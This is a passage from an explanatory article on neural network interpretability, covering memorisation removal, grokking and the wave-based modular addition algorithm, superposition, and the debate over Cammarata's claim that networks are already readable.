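Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a way to separate much of the memorised text from the rest of a model's abilities. They split weight matrices into components and estimated how sharply the loss curves along each one, averaged over many examples. Recalling a particular passage may depend heavily on a few components, but other passages depend on different ones, so low average curvature is a sign that a component matters for few examples. If a component has a curvature of 20 for one example in 100 and zero for the others, its average is 0.2, whereas a component with a curvature of 1 for every example has an average of 1.

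They removed the components with the lowest curvature from three layers of OLMo-2 7B. Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
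| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model set out the same steps as the original and reached the same sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. The edit reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed.

The arithmetic result could mean that the model memorised many sums, or that it calculates them with precise machinery that little else uses. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which, since both would produce low average curvature. They also warn that removed memories may return if the model trains further.

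The same method worked on an image network trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. Before the edit, the network gave 81.6% of those pictures their random label and 10.5% their true one. Afterwards, it gave 3.5% their random label and 66.5% their true one, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had already learned the general pattern before the edit, but the memorised labels were overriding it.

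### Analogy to stored examples

A model can also handle a new case by its similarity to particular training examples, without a general rule. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested this with English nouns formed from adjectives. Adjectives in *-able* usually take *-ity* (*availability*) and those in *-ish* take *-ness* (*selfishness*), but those in *-ive* and *-ous* vary.

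Researchers invented 50 adjectives for each ending they studied and recorded which noun GPT-J, an open language model, assigned a higher probability. They compared these results with the predictions of two simpler models fitted to words from GPT-J's training data. One derived rules, and the other compared each new adjective with stored examples. For *-able* and *-ish*, the two simpler models made identical predictions, so a match with GPT-J could not show whether it used rules or comparisons with stored examples.

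The irregular endings were more informative. For the invented adjective *pepulative*, the rule model chose *-ity*, following a rule for adjectives ending in *-tive*. GPT-J chose *-ness*, as did the analogy model when it took word frequency into account. The similar word *manipulative* explains the choice, because *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the training data and *manipulativity* only 26 times.

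The frequency-based analogy model matched GPT-J on 70.3% of the *-ous* adjectives, compared with 65.7% for the best rule model. For *-ive* the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, not a statistically significant difference. These margins are modest, and each model failed to match about a third of GPT-J's choices. Hofmann and colleagues also found that the frequency of individual words affected GPT-J even on regular endings, where a rule should treat every word alike. People, by contrast, seem to generalise from how many different words follow a pattern, regardless of how often each word occurs.

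Rules and analogies overlap in a network. Irie and colleagues' formula shows that a layer trained by plain gradient descent responds to a new input according to how similar that input is to past inputs. If the activations entering the layer reflected only an adjective's ending, all adjectives in *-ish* would be identical inputs, and analogy would give the same results as a rule.

### Simple for which network?

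Whether a function counts as simple depends on how one describes it, because a description that is short in one language may be long in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have only one adjustable number, α. Adjusting α is enough to match any pattern of yes-or-no labels on suitably chosen points. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single function to generalisation without an assumption about the data. They add that a network's success may be evidence that the world is simple, but then that simplicity can't also explain the success.

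A network's architecture strongly affects which functions are simple for it. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network of fully connected layers with 1.7 million weights, slightly more than Inception had. It too fitted the true labels perfectly, but its test accuracy was 52.39%, compared with Inception's 85.75%. Inception applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so it can easily express a function that recognises an object wherever it appears. The fully connected network's architecture doesn't distinguish neighbouring pixels from distant ones. If someone shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way, this network would learn just as well, but Inception would lose its advantage.

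A strong bias implies poor generalisation on data that depart from it, as Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) note in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*. Even when a simple function predicts the labels well, it may not be the one people intended. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that an easy solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that will fail elsewhere. It therefore uses a deliberately limited network to check for shortcuts. If that network can do the task, the dataset may contain one.

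## Can a learned rule be read off the weights of a small network?

For one small task, modular addition, the learned rule can very nearly be read off the weights. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With the seven numbers 0 to 6, 3 + 5 is 8, which wraps around to 1. Mathematicians write this as 3 + 5 = 1 (mod 7) and call 7 the modulus.

In this task, each number has its own input unit, as each person did in Hinton's family tree network, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3. The network trains on some of the pairs and their sums, and is then tested on the rest of the addition table.

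### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables for addition, division and other operations. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right in under 1,000 steps, but it showed little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to get nearly all of that half right. They called this late shift from memorising to generalising "grokking".

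The delay depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. In a task that involved combining permutations, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, cutting the training data by 1% lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy usually rose together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to training. For x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalise in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

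Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) reports it on images, language and molecules, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in models as simple as linear regression. But researchers best understand what the network ends up learning when the task is modular addition.

### Adding with angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. After it had grokked, they noticed that its weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input number increased. They used these waves to work out the algorithm the network had learned.

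The network turns each number a into an angle of 360° × ka/p, where p is the modulus and k is a frequency. Adding the angles then adds the numbers modulo p, because full turns don't change an angle's direction. If p is 7 and k is 1, the number 3 becomes 154.3° and 5 becomes 257.1°. They add up to 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, the angle for 1.

The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, and combines two angles using a standard identity from trigonometry:

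cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A similar identity gives the sine. The multiplications take place in the hidden units and in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. The network then scores every candidate answer c by adding up one cosine for each frequency it uses:

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine is never more than 1, and for the right answer every cosine in the sum equals 1. These are the scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7:

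| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1, only slightly ahead of 0 and 2, which score 0.62 because they are next to it on the circle. The other frequencies place the numbers around the circle in different orders, so an answer that is close to the right one at one frequency is far away at another.

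With a larger modulus, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the best wrong one. Modulo 113, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

### Checking the algorithm against the network

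The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and 433 of the 512 hidden units respond mainly to a single frequency. The weights from the hidden units to the answers consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues also used ablation to test whether the network depends on these waves. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When they removed only the ten patterns from the hidden activations, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

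Because they knew the algorithm, they could follow its development through training, including the long period when test accuracy barely changed. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples and did not use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it relied on them increasingly, though the test loss stayed flat. The test loss fell only after that, as weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers. The rule therefore formed gradually, before the sudden improvement. These networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation, although Power and colleagues' division run used no weight decay.

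The same approach has worked on a very different network, an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that this network also combined waves using trigonometric identities.

### Rebuilding a network that failed

If the waves are the rule, a network that keeps only the waves should still be able to add. Swaroop (2026) tried this in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, using networks that had failed to learn addition.

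The networks had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. Each hidden unit had 97 weights for the first number, 97 for the second and 97 leading to the possible answers. In networks that generalised, the input weights of most units formed square waves, switching between one high and one low value at regular intervals. Earlier studies had described smooth waves, and Swaroop found square ones only with ReLU units.

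A wave has a frequency and a phase, which is how far the wave is shifted sideways. In every unit with a clear wave, the three sets of weights had the same frequency, and the output phase was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases:

φ_out = φ_a + φ_b

This relation makes the unit useful. The unit is most active when both numbers fall on the high parts of their waves, around φ_a and φ_b. Their sum then tends to fall around φ_a + φ_b, where the output wave gives the most support.

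Swaroop also trained networks on data in which up to 30% of the answers were wrong. With 30% wrong, the trained networks averaged 0.40% accuracy on the rest of the table, worse than guessing (1.03%). Swaroop then rebuilt each network without further training. The procedure kept one frequency and three phases for each unit, replaced all 291 of its weights with ideal waves of equal height (square for the inputs and cosine for the outputs), and set the biases to zero. The rebuilt networks averaged 95.8%.

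The next table gives accuracy on the rest of the addition table, averaged over 15 runs. "Early" is when the network first got 99% of its training examples right.

| Wrong training answers | Trained, early (%) | Rebuilt, early (%) | Trained, final (%) | Rebuilt, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 85.20 | 99.98 | 99.92 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 84.04 | 55.18 | 99.45 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 78.03 | 5.23 | 98.47 |
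| 30% | 0.10 | 67.60 | 0.40 | 95.82 |

### How much did the analyst supply?

Swaroop concludes that the networks had already encoded the right algorithm while they were memorising, and that grokking only sharpens it. But much of the rebuilt networks' structure comes from the rebuilding procedure, since Swaroop chose the ideal waves, the single frequency per unit and the equal heights. Someone who knows the algorithm can even build a working network without training one. The 256-unit networks that Swaroop built from scratch, with random input phases and each output phase set to their sum, averaged 98.49%.

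As a control, the same procedure was applied to random weights. It also found a frequency and three phases for every unit and turned them into equally tidy waves. Networks rebuilt from these waves scored about 1 in 97, the same as guessing, because their phases were unrelated. The 95.8% score therefore depended on a relation between phases that training had put into the weights.

Early in training that relation was very faint. In three runs without wrong answers, no unit had a clear wave at that stage. The average score on Swaroop's measure of wave regularity was 2.57, within the range of 2 to 3 expected from random numbers. Only 16% of units had the same main frequency in all three sets of weights.

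The rebuilt networks could still score 85% because hundreds of units each add weak support for the right answer, which is enough once the procedure has removed everything else. Even in Swaroop's ideal construction, a single unit is unreliable, since its average support for the right answer is only 0.3 times the size of its typical random variation. Combining 256 independent units makes that ratio 16 times as large, or about 4.8.

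So the weights carried information about the rule before the network used it well enough to answer correctly. Swaroop's claim holds if "encoded" means an observer can recover the rule, but not if it means the rule governs what the network does. The procedure resembles a probe whose designer already knows what to look for.

The procedure can also miss a rule that the network does use. Networks with tanh units instead of ReLUs learned addition and scored 99.6%, but their rebuilt versions scored 0.8%. In the original networks, each output phase either equalled the sum of the input phases or differed from it by half a turn, and the procedure didn't allow for that difference.

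Random weights are also a fairly weak control. Even in Swaroop's noisiest data, 70% of the answers were right. Rebuilding networks trained on entirely random answers would be a stricter test, because those weights would come from training with no rule to find.

### Clock or pizza?

Networks can also add with angles in more than one way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and described a rival, the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply cosines, which is awkward for ReLU units without help from attention. The Pizza instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum from the line. The score at frequency k is

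|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor depends only on how far apart the two numbers are. For 3 and 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, it is 0.62, which shrinks every candidate's score equally, so 1 still scores highest. For 0 and 3, which are almost opposite each other on the circle, it is only 0.22. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, so their midpoint is the centre and can't be used to find their sum. Using several frequencies solves most of this problem. At frequency 2, for example, the factor for 0 and 3 is 0.90.

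Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 59 with its attention held constant. When they kept one of its circles and removed the others, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. A standard transformer behaved more like the Clock. As they increased the strength of attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at higher strengths.

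Zhong and colleagues also found solutions that used neither algorithm. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a twisted curve. The researchers left those algorithms for later work, so nobody had yet worked out how those networks solved the task.

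Researchers disagree even about networks that do use circles. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They analysed all the hidden units with the same frequency together, rather than one unit at a time. In both networks, the inputs to these units formed the same flat disc, as expected for the Pizza. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had also described the two as variants of a single, more abstract algorithm.

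Both sides had every weight, and both found waves in them. They disagree about how the hidden layer combines the waves.

### Why gradient descent arrives at waves

To explain why training produces waves, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, followed individual hidden units from the start of training. A unit's random starting weights are a mixture of all frequencies. Each frequency grows at its own pace, and faster as it gets stronger. A frequency that starts out strong, with phases already close to the right relation, soon dominates the unit. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which the starting weights are the tickets.

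They also calculated how well the units' votes add up. Their formula assumes that units square their input instead of applying a ReLU, that every frequency is represented and that the phases are evenly spread. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer, 1, scores 2.5, up to a common factor. There are false peaks of 0.75 at 6 and 3 because they are twice 3 and twice 5 (modulo 7), and all the other answers score −1.

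Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that He and colleagues' analysis presupposes that waves matter by describing the weights as waves from the beginning. They derive the waves from the data instead. When the first number is 2, the addition table pairs 0 with 2, 1 with 3, 2 with 4 and so on, so the answers are the second numbers shifted by two places. Every row is a shift of this kind. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency. While the weights are small, the data affect the gradient mainly through these shifts, so each frequency develops almost independently of the others.

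Within a unit, a frequency has three strengths, one for each set of weights, and each strength grows in proportion to the product of the other two. If all three equal u and the phases are aligned, then

du/dt = Cu² − λu

where λ is the weight decay and C is the same for every frequency. The frequency grows only if u starts above λ/C, and otherwise it dies out. Without weight decay, doubling the starting strength would halve the time the frequency takes to shoot up.

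In Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, the data determined the order of learning because some patterns were stronger than others. In the full addition table, no frequency is stronger than the others, so chance differences in the starting weights determine which ones a unit learns. Two networks trained on the same table can therefore use different frequencies.

Wang and colleagues tested weight decay by training a network on 80% of the table with a tenth of the answers wrong. Without weight decay, the network memorised everything and failed the test completely. With a decay of 0.0001, it fitted the wrong answers but also generalised. With 0.0005, it generalised without fitting the wrong answers, and with 0.001 it failed to learn. Their derivation assumes small weights and smooth units, so it describes the start of training better than the end.

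### What the learning rule changes

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) asked whether a different learning rule leads to a different solution. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on addition modulo 31. All the rules that led to grokking produced the same wave-based algorithm, but the number of units that implemented it varied widely.

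With backpropagation and Adam, the solution in the first hidden layer was equivalent to about 154 equally important units, and about 84 units were nearly unused. Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that the weights into each unit received a gradient of the same overall size. This spread the solution over about 254 units, though test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The solution had been concentrated in fewer units because weight decay shrank the weights of units whose gradients were too small to offset it. When the researchers reduced the decay for those units and left the gradients unchanged, the solution spread out in the same way.

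Of eight other optimizers, only Nero, which adjusts the gradient separately for each unit, also spread the solution out. Muon produced a concentrated solution like Adam's. That solution generalised, although Muon's did not in Dragutinović and colleagues' tests.

Networks trained with some learning rules never learned the algorithm. Feedback alignment replaces the connecting weights in the backward pass with fixed random numbers, so its error signals are not true gradients. Networks trained this way fitted the training examples but scored near zero on the test for all 15,000 passes. So did networks trained with a rule that kept only the sign of each gradient entry.

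Concentrated and spread-out solutions have different practical strengths. Sager and colleagues could remove 62% of the units from the concentrated network, smallest first, before accuracy fell below 90%, but 20% from the spread-out one. The concentrated network also learned subtraction in 640 further passes, largely by using its idle units, while the spread-out network needed 1,540. But the spread-out network was less affected when they removed units at random.

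The 84 idle units result from how Adam and weight decay interact, but a researcher reading the weights might take them as evidence that addition modulo 31 needs only the other 172. When Sager and colleagues switched a trained network to equalised gradients, its solution spread across nearly the whole layer within 300 passes.

### What made the reading possible

Researchers found the waves because they knew which mathematics to use. Without the right mathematics, a learned rule can be hard to see, as happened with multiplication. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113 and looked for waves in the usual way, but none of the network's 512 hidden units had a clear frequency. Earlier researchers had seen the same apparent disorder and reported that networks need every frequency to multiply.

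The disorder disappears when the numbers are reordered. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Since 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Multiplying numbers therefore means adding their exponents, which wrap around after six. When Nguyen put the numbers from 1 to 112 in order of their exponents, 496 of the 512 units had a single clear frequency. An analyst who didn't know about the exponents would have seen only noise in the same weights. Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that the two tasks are equivalent for a network, because its inputs are arbitrary symbols.

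Knowing the whole task also helped. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, so Nanda and colleagues could run all of them, record every unit's activity and compare it with the right answer. The waves are visible in the full table, but they might not be visible in a few hundred scattered examples.

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had only about 227,000 weights and performed one task. They report that the analysis still took a great deal of manual work, and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this task. Llama 3.1 405B has almost two million times as many weights.

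## Why are the weights of a large model hard to read?

A larger network takes longer to read, but most of the other obstacles appear even in networks with only a handful of weights.

### Different weights, same function

Swapping hidden units A and B in the worked network, along with all their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Neither does doubling A's input weights and halving its output weight, as with the spelling unit. Any positive factor would work in place of two, because multiplying a ReLU's sum by a positive factor multiplies its activation by the same factor.

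So neither a weight's position nor its size means much by itself. The 256 hidden units in Swaroop's addition networks could be arranged in about 10⁵⁰⁷ orders without changing any answers. Two networks with exactly the same rule could look unrelated to someone comparing them weight by weight.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that word vectors allow even more freedom. Suppose a model's vectors have two numbers, the first for royalty and the second for gender, so that *king* is (1, 1) and *queen* is (1, −1). Rotating all the vectors by 45 degrees turns *king* into (0, 1.41) and *queen* into (1.41, 0). If the weights that receive the vectors undo the rotation, the model behaves exactly as before. But a reader would now find one number that seems to stand for queens and another for kings, rather than one for royalty and one for gender.

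A rotation would change what a layer of ReLUs computes, because each ReLU acts on its own unit's sum. Only reordering and rescaling the units preserve the computation. This gives researchers some reason to hope that individual hidden units, usually called neurons, have meanings of their own.

### A weight needs a name at both ends

A weight of 0.8 from neuron 208 to neuron 342 is uninformative until someone finds out what the two neurons respond to. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare reading weights to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights are the instructions and the neurons are the variables, and the reader has to work out what each variable stands for before the instructions make sense.

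Researchers studied InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. To find out what a neuron responded to, they generated a picture that activated it strongly. Having such pictures for the neurons feeding into one that responds to cars let them interpret its weights, which would otherwise have been a block of numbers. The weights favour windows in the upper part of the input image and wheels in the lower part.

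A reader can skip unnamed neurons between two layers by multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the paths, but the result can mislead. InceptionV1 has neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture. In a simplified version, one neuron detects fine texture on the left and coarse on the right, and another detects the reverse. The input for fine texture on the left connects to the first neuron with a weight of 1 and to the second with a weight of −1, and both neurons connect to the boundary neuron with a weight of 1. The paths add up to 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, as if fine texture on the left had no effect. But when the network runs, the ReLU turns the second neuron's −1 into 0, so the boundary neuron receives 1.

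Voss and colleagues usually looked at a neuron's largest weights and left out the many small ones. They say they don't know how much this misses. If a neuron has ten input weights of 1 and 2,000 of 0.01, and all its inputs are equally active, the small weights together contribute twice as much as the large ones.

### One computation across many matrices

Suppose each of ten layers adds 0.1 to a running total, and the model answers "yes" if the total exceeds 0.95. Removing any one layer changes the answer from "yes" to "no", even though no single layer contains the decision.

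Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, found something similar in small transformers, with 315,000 to 2.2 million weights, that learned three tasks at once, all modulo 97: x + y, xy and x² + y². For each matrix in the part shared by the three tasks, Xu kept only the 64 strongest of the 128 or 256 singular modes in the change that training had made (the number of modes in a matrix is its rank). Average accuracy over the three tasks fell from at least 97.9% to between 3% and 87%, and was lowest in the networks with the strongest weight decay.

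The modes that Xu removed were weak. The 50 strongest modes accounted for about 88% of the squared size of the changes, but with only those modes kept, the networks did no better than guessing. Likewise, in the table of animals and plants, the two strongest modes account for 83% of the squared size but don't distinguish the canary from the salmon.

Xu got a much shorter description from the history of training. Each saved copy of the network is one long list of the weights from all the matrices, and training traces a path through the space of such lists. Xu rebuilt the shared part with 93–99% accuracy from five directions in that space. Xu calls this "holographic encoding" because the algorithm lies in changes coordinated across all the matrices. But each direction is as long as the list of weights, so the five directions don't reduce the algorithm to five numbers. Xu also calculated them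 from a path that ends at the finished network, so someone who has only the finished weights can't calculate them.

The three tasks also shared every matrix, so they could not be separated by taking the matrices one at a time. Removing any one of the first three directions broke all three tasks. But Xu could separate addition from the others by removing ten directions chosen for their effect on the addition loss, which lowered addition accuracy by 10–35 percentage points and accuracy on the other tasks by less than one.

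### A few weights on which everything depends

A weight's size is a poor guide to how much it matters, because its contribution also depends on the input it multiplies. A weight of 10 on an input of 0.001 contributes 0.01, while a weight of 1 on an input of 500 contributes 500.

Some language models contain a few extremely important "super weights", which Yu and colleagues identified in 2025 by tracing unusually large activations back to their source. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting these weights to zero in OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a model that always divided its probability equally among ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. In the smaller OLMo-1B, perplexity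 rose by a factor of 3,663.

Despite this damage, OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of four-choice science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. OLMo-1B's accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing.

In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed weights chosen by size alone and found no measurable effect. This confirms that a large weight isn't necessarily important. Those models could still have super weights, because the researchers didn't trace their activations.

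OLMo-1B scored 60.65% on the science questions before further training. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only its 4,096 largest weights on similar questions and froze the rest, it scored 26.3%, about the same as guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the layers that contain most of the largest ones, it scored 64.18%. The largest weights seem to work only in combination with others that must change with them.

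### More features than neurons

A single neuron may respond to several things that seem unrelated, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. The most famous example, in InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it by storing three colours in two numbers. The three directions are 120 degrees apart:

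- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−½, √3/2)
- blue: (−½, −√3/2)

The network stores a mixture by adding up the directions of the colours in it. It recovers a colour by taking the dot product of the stored pair of numbers with that colour's direction. The dot product of red with green is 1 × (−½) + 0 × √3/2 = −½, and the other two pairs of colours give the same result. Storing red therefore produces a reading of −½ for green and for blue. These false readings are called interference, and a ReLU can remove them when they are negative.

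| Colours present | Stored as | Readings for red, green, blue | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A colour present alone comes back perfectly, and two present together each come back at half strength, but all three together cancel out. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. If each colour is present in a tenth of the inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 3% of inputs. If each is present in half the inputs, that figure rises to 50%.

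In this example, the first number responds to all three colours and the second responds to two, so both would look polysemantic. Someone studying only the second number would see that green raises it and blue lowers it, but would learn nothing about red.

### Evidence from toy models

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can arrive at such arrangements by itself. Their toy model squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list Wx and then reconstructs the original as

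ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and the biases b to make the reconstruction accurate, and errors on more important features count more in the loss. The researchers generated the features at random, so they knew exactly which ones there were to find.

In one experiment, the model was given five features to store in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the model never stored more features than it had dimensions, however often the features were absent.

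Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31, so one active feature gives each of its two neighbours a reading of about 0.31. A ReLU alone would not remove these readings, because they are positive. Adding a bias of −0.31 removes them but also reduces the true reading from 1 to 0.69. This fails when two features that share a neighbour are active together. Their directions have a dot product of −0.81, so each gets a reading of only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them gets 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, both active features read 0 and the inactive one reads 0.31.

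The toy models could also compute with overlapping features, for instance by finding their absolute values. This led Elhage and colleagues to suggest that a real network may be a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which each feature has its own neuron. But they cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

### What theory adds

More dimensions leave room for many more features. If n directions of length 1 share d dimensions, at least one pair must have a dot product, ignoring its sign, of

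√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

or more. For three features in two dimensions, this gives ½, so no arrangement beats 120 degrees. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, it gives only 0.03.

Interference from many active features can still add up. Ivanitskiy and colleagues considered features that are either on or off and asked when a ReLU readout identifies exactly which ones are on. With suitably spread directions, the readout succeeds for almost all random patterns as long as the number of active features is at most on the order of d/log n. The limit for guaranteed success on every pattern is on the order of √d.

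How many features fit also depends on how the network reads them. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two features stored in a single dimension, for example one as a positive number and the other as a negative one. As the features become sparser, a readout with ReLUs recovers both almost perfectly, but a linear one misses at least half the variation in each. They also review proofs that computing new features can require more neurons than storing the results. So even if a layer has room for a million features, the next layer may not be able to use them.

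Shi and colleagues distinguish superposition from polysemantic neurons, which are only one possible sign of it. Two features at right angles don't interfere, but if they are rotated 45 degrees off the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both. A neuron may also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. A comment on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of entropy, which rises in many situations, such as two gases mixing, that seem unrelated to someone who has never heard of it.

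### Were the classic examples misread?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped find at OpenAI. One example was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Its discoverers thought the car feature was being stored among the dog features so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no second published circuit of this kind. Cammarata also interprets the neuron for cats and cars as responding to a V shape that both share.

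InceptionV1's last layer had seemed especially chaotic, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. Superposition would instead predict that a shortage of neurons makes unrelated things share one.

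For language models, the claim is about a neuron's two poles, its positive and negative activations. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate, which is close to zero for most inputs, and a weighted sum, which can be positive or negative. If the gate is 2 and the sum is −3, the activation is −6, and the neuron adds −6 times its output weights to the model's running calculation. The two poles can have different jobs. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron counts as clean here if each pole has one job, even though the whole neuron may then have two.

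Cammarata thinks most of what still looks polysemantic comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron takes on new jobs alongside its old ones as it develops. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the two jobs were unrelated. Unlike superposition, this process leaves a connection between the jobs that researchers can find.

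The essay describes its argument as a working hypothesis and its audits of Qwen3-32B as preliminary. It says the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as "one thing". Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that stands to gain if networks turn out to be readable. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Goodfire's investors include Anthropic.

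Some researchers welcomed the essay as a historic advance, but others disagreed. A summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), gives three replies:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of top models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay leaves the public with an unrealistic view of the field.
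- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of how a transformer adds with angles, found the work interesting but no significant change to the overall picture.

Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Cammarata told *MIT Technology Review* that some people had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

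Hilton's figure and Cammarata's contradict each other less than they seem to, because a label for a neuron describes when the neuron is active or what it promotes without explaining how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

### The companion paper and its critics

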